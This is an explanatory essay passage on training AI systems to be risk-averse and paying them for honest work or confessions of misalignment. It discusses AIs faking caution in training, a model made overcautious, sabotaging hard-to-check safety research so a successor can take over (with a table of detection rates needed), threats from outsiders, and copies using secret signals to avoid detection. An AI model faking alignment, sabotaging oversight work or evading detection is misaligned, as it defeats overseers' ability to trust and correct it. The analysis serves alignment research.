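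They also trained a *reward model*, which scores answers instead of giving them. It scored cautious reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Recognising a cautious answer therefore seems much easier than giving one. Similarly, the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested could recognise a better outcome but didn't consistently prefer it. A good scorer could still help train other models.

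### Training a cautious character

A model may carry over a trait more reliably if it learns what kind of agent it is rather than which answers to give. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B. They wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements about having enough and valuing each further dollar less, along with the CARA formula. The teacher was a frozen copy of each model with the constitution in its prompt. The model in training answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the constitution, and the training moved its choice of words towards the teacher's. None of the questions was a menu of options with numerical odds, the format Zhang and colleagues used.

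The test questions did use that format. In one, an AI with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if its gamble fails. The second gamble is worth about $665,000 more on average, but a CARA agent rejects it because it is more likely to fail. On questions like this, the character-trained models did about as well as models trained on the format itself.

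Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format in four ways. They hid the decision inside a longer piece of work, made the model act through a software tool, replaced the numerical odds with words such as "likely", or let it divide up a budget freely. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time. The models trained on the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. When there was no list of options, they often answered as if there were one and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

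These results come from the best of 12 constitutions for each model, so a developer picking one in advance should expect weaker results. On the two Gemma models, Zhang and colleagues' methods did as well or better in the changed formats. This is surprising, because the Gemma models had absorbed the cautious character much more readily than the Qwen models. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. It answered without calculating and turned down even favourable gambles that a CARA agent would narrowly accept. An AI like that might prefer a nearly certain small theft to a fair wage.

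As a side effect, the training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, as measured by a questionnaire. Their general knowledge scores and stated interest in wealth hardly changed, and their stated interest in power shifted only modestly. Greater impatience would make deferred payments more expensive. At a 10% discount rate, the promise worth $394 today would have to pay about $633 in five years. At 50%, it would have to pay about $2,990, which an AI might find harder to believe. Developers would rely on deferred payments for the work that matters most, so they should test for this effect before using the method.

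### Faked caution

A capable AI with large ambitions might give cautious answers in training because it knew its developers wanted them. Forethought acknowledges that such an AI could get through training with its goals intact and rebel later, but gives two main reasons why this is less likely than for other training targets. First, caution is a broad target, since an AI can still want paperclips as long as it wants them in a way that makes it cautious about resources. Second, GPT-4o learned to make cautious choices from only 32 examples, so trainers might instil caution before an AI understands its situation well enough to fake it.

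But caution learned early would have to last through the rest of training. Commercial training might reward the highest average payoff, as the trend towards risk neutrality in OpenAI's models suggests. If it does, developers would probably have to reinforce caution near the end of training, when the AI might be able to fake it.

Offering an AI a deal partly tests whether it is misaligned. Suppose developers think an AI has a 60% chance of being aligned, a 20% chance of being misaligned but cautious, and a 20% chance of being misaligned and ambitious. They offer a payment for confessing, which all cautious, misaligned AIs would accept and no others would. If the AI stays silent, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 40% to 25%, but the chance that it is misaligned and ambitious, the most dangerous possibility, rises from 20% to 25%.

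### Bids and threats from outsiders

Rivals could also bid for a cautious AI, but Forethought expects the AI to trust its developers more, partly because any outside offer might be a test. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay it anything, it will stay with its developers even if the outsider offers the universe.

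The same reasoning works against developers with a poor record. If the AI thought the outsider had a 52% chance of paying, an offer of about $330 would be enough to make it leave. If the developers raised their own offer to $1,000, the outsider would only need to raise its offer to about $400. Developers would therefore protect themselves better by keeping their promises than by raising wages.

Threats are harder to deal with than false offers. Suppose an outsider threatens the AI that wants blue paperclips and dreads red ones, saying they will make 2,000 red ones unless it abandons its job. If its developers were offering it $394, the AI would still give in if it thought the chance of the outsider carrying out the threat was more than about 1 in 500 million. The suspicion that protects it against false offers hardly helps here, because it would obey even if it were almost certain that the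 threat was a bluff.

Threats are a much smaller problem if the worst outcome for the AI is having nothing, because a threat could then take away only its wages and savings. Developers who train an AI to be cautious therefore need to consider how bad outcomes can be by its standards, as well as how little satisfies it. They could also reward it for reporting threats, but the reward might be far too small for an AI that dreads red paperclips.

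### Work that is hard to check

Mallen also objects that payment can only elicit work as good as developers can measure. A misaligned AI might be paid for safety research that looks sound but helps its successor take over. Forethought suggests deferring payment, auditing samples in depth and having a different AI criticise the work.

How good the checks need to be depends on how useful the sabotage would be. Suppose a cautious AI thinks there is a 90% chance that developers will pay for good research, and that the payment would give it almost everything it wants. Bad research has some chance of leading to a takeover from which it would benefit just as much. If no takeover follows, it has the same chance of payment as for good work, unless developers catch the sabotage. It does good work if it expects them to catch sabotage at least this often:

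| Chance that bad work leads to a takeover | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% or more | No chance is high enough |

Fairly weak checks are enough over most of this range, because a takeover would give a cautious AI little that a payment wouldn't. But a linear AI would want more than 11% of everything to do the work honestly, even if it had a 10% chance of takeover and was certain to be caught. These figures depend on how competent the AI thinks its developers are, and an AI much better at research than its supervisors might reasonably expect them never to catch it.

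Mallen also doubts that cautious AIs would be much use in work that involves taking risks, such as running a large company. Forethought answers that the caution applies only to the AI's own resources. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and design bonuses that lead them to take sensible risks with the fund's money. The constitution that Dhoot and colleagues used includes the same distinction, with an instruction to follow a user's attitude to risk when handling the user's money. The AI's caution carried over less strongly to a user's money than to its own computing time, which is roughly the desired result.

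### How much a paid confession proves

Greenblatt objects that people would take a failed takeover more seriously than a deal. This objection has some force, since an AI might confess to misalignment it doesn't have. Redwood Research expects some models to offer a deal without having sabotaged anything. Payment could also encourage bad behaviour. Transformer gives the example of a company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI might take as a reason to scheme and save the evidence. A single payment for everything the AI reveals would reduce this incentive.

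Suppose developers think an AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If 80% of misaligned AIs would confess for money, but 20% of aligned AIs would also confess in an attempt to be helpful, a confession raises the probability only to 31%. If the AI reveals a secret signal that its copies really have been using to avoid detection, which only 1% of aligned AIs could do, the probability rises to about 90%. Forethought also suggests having teams who don't know what the AI has confessed try to identify its goal from its internal workings.

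Evidence of this kind would probably convince the researchers who examined it. It is less certain to persuade a company's leaders or a government to delay a profitable model, because they would have to trust the researchers, whereas everyone can see the damage from an attack. But developers can collect it from several models and repeat the tests for sceptics, without first having to survive a takeover attempt.
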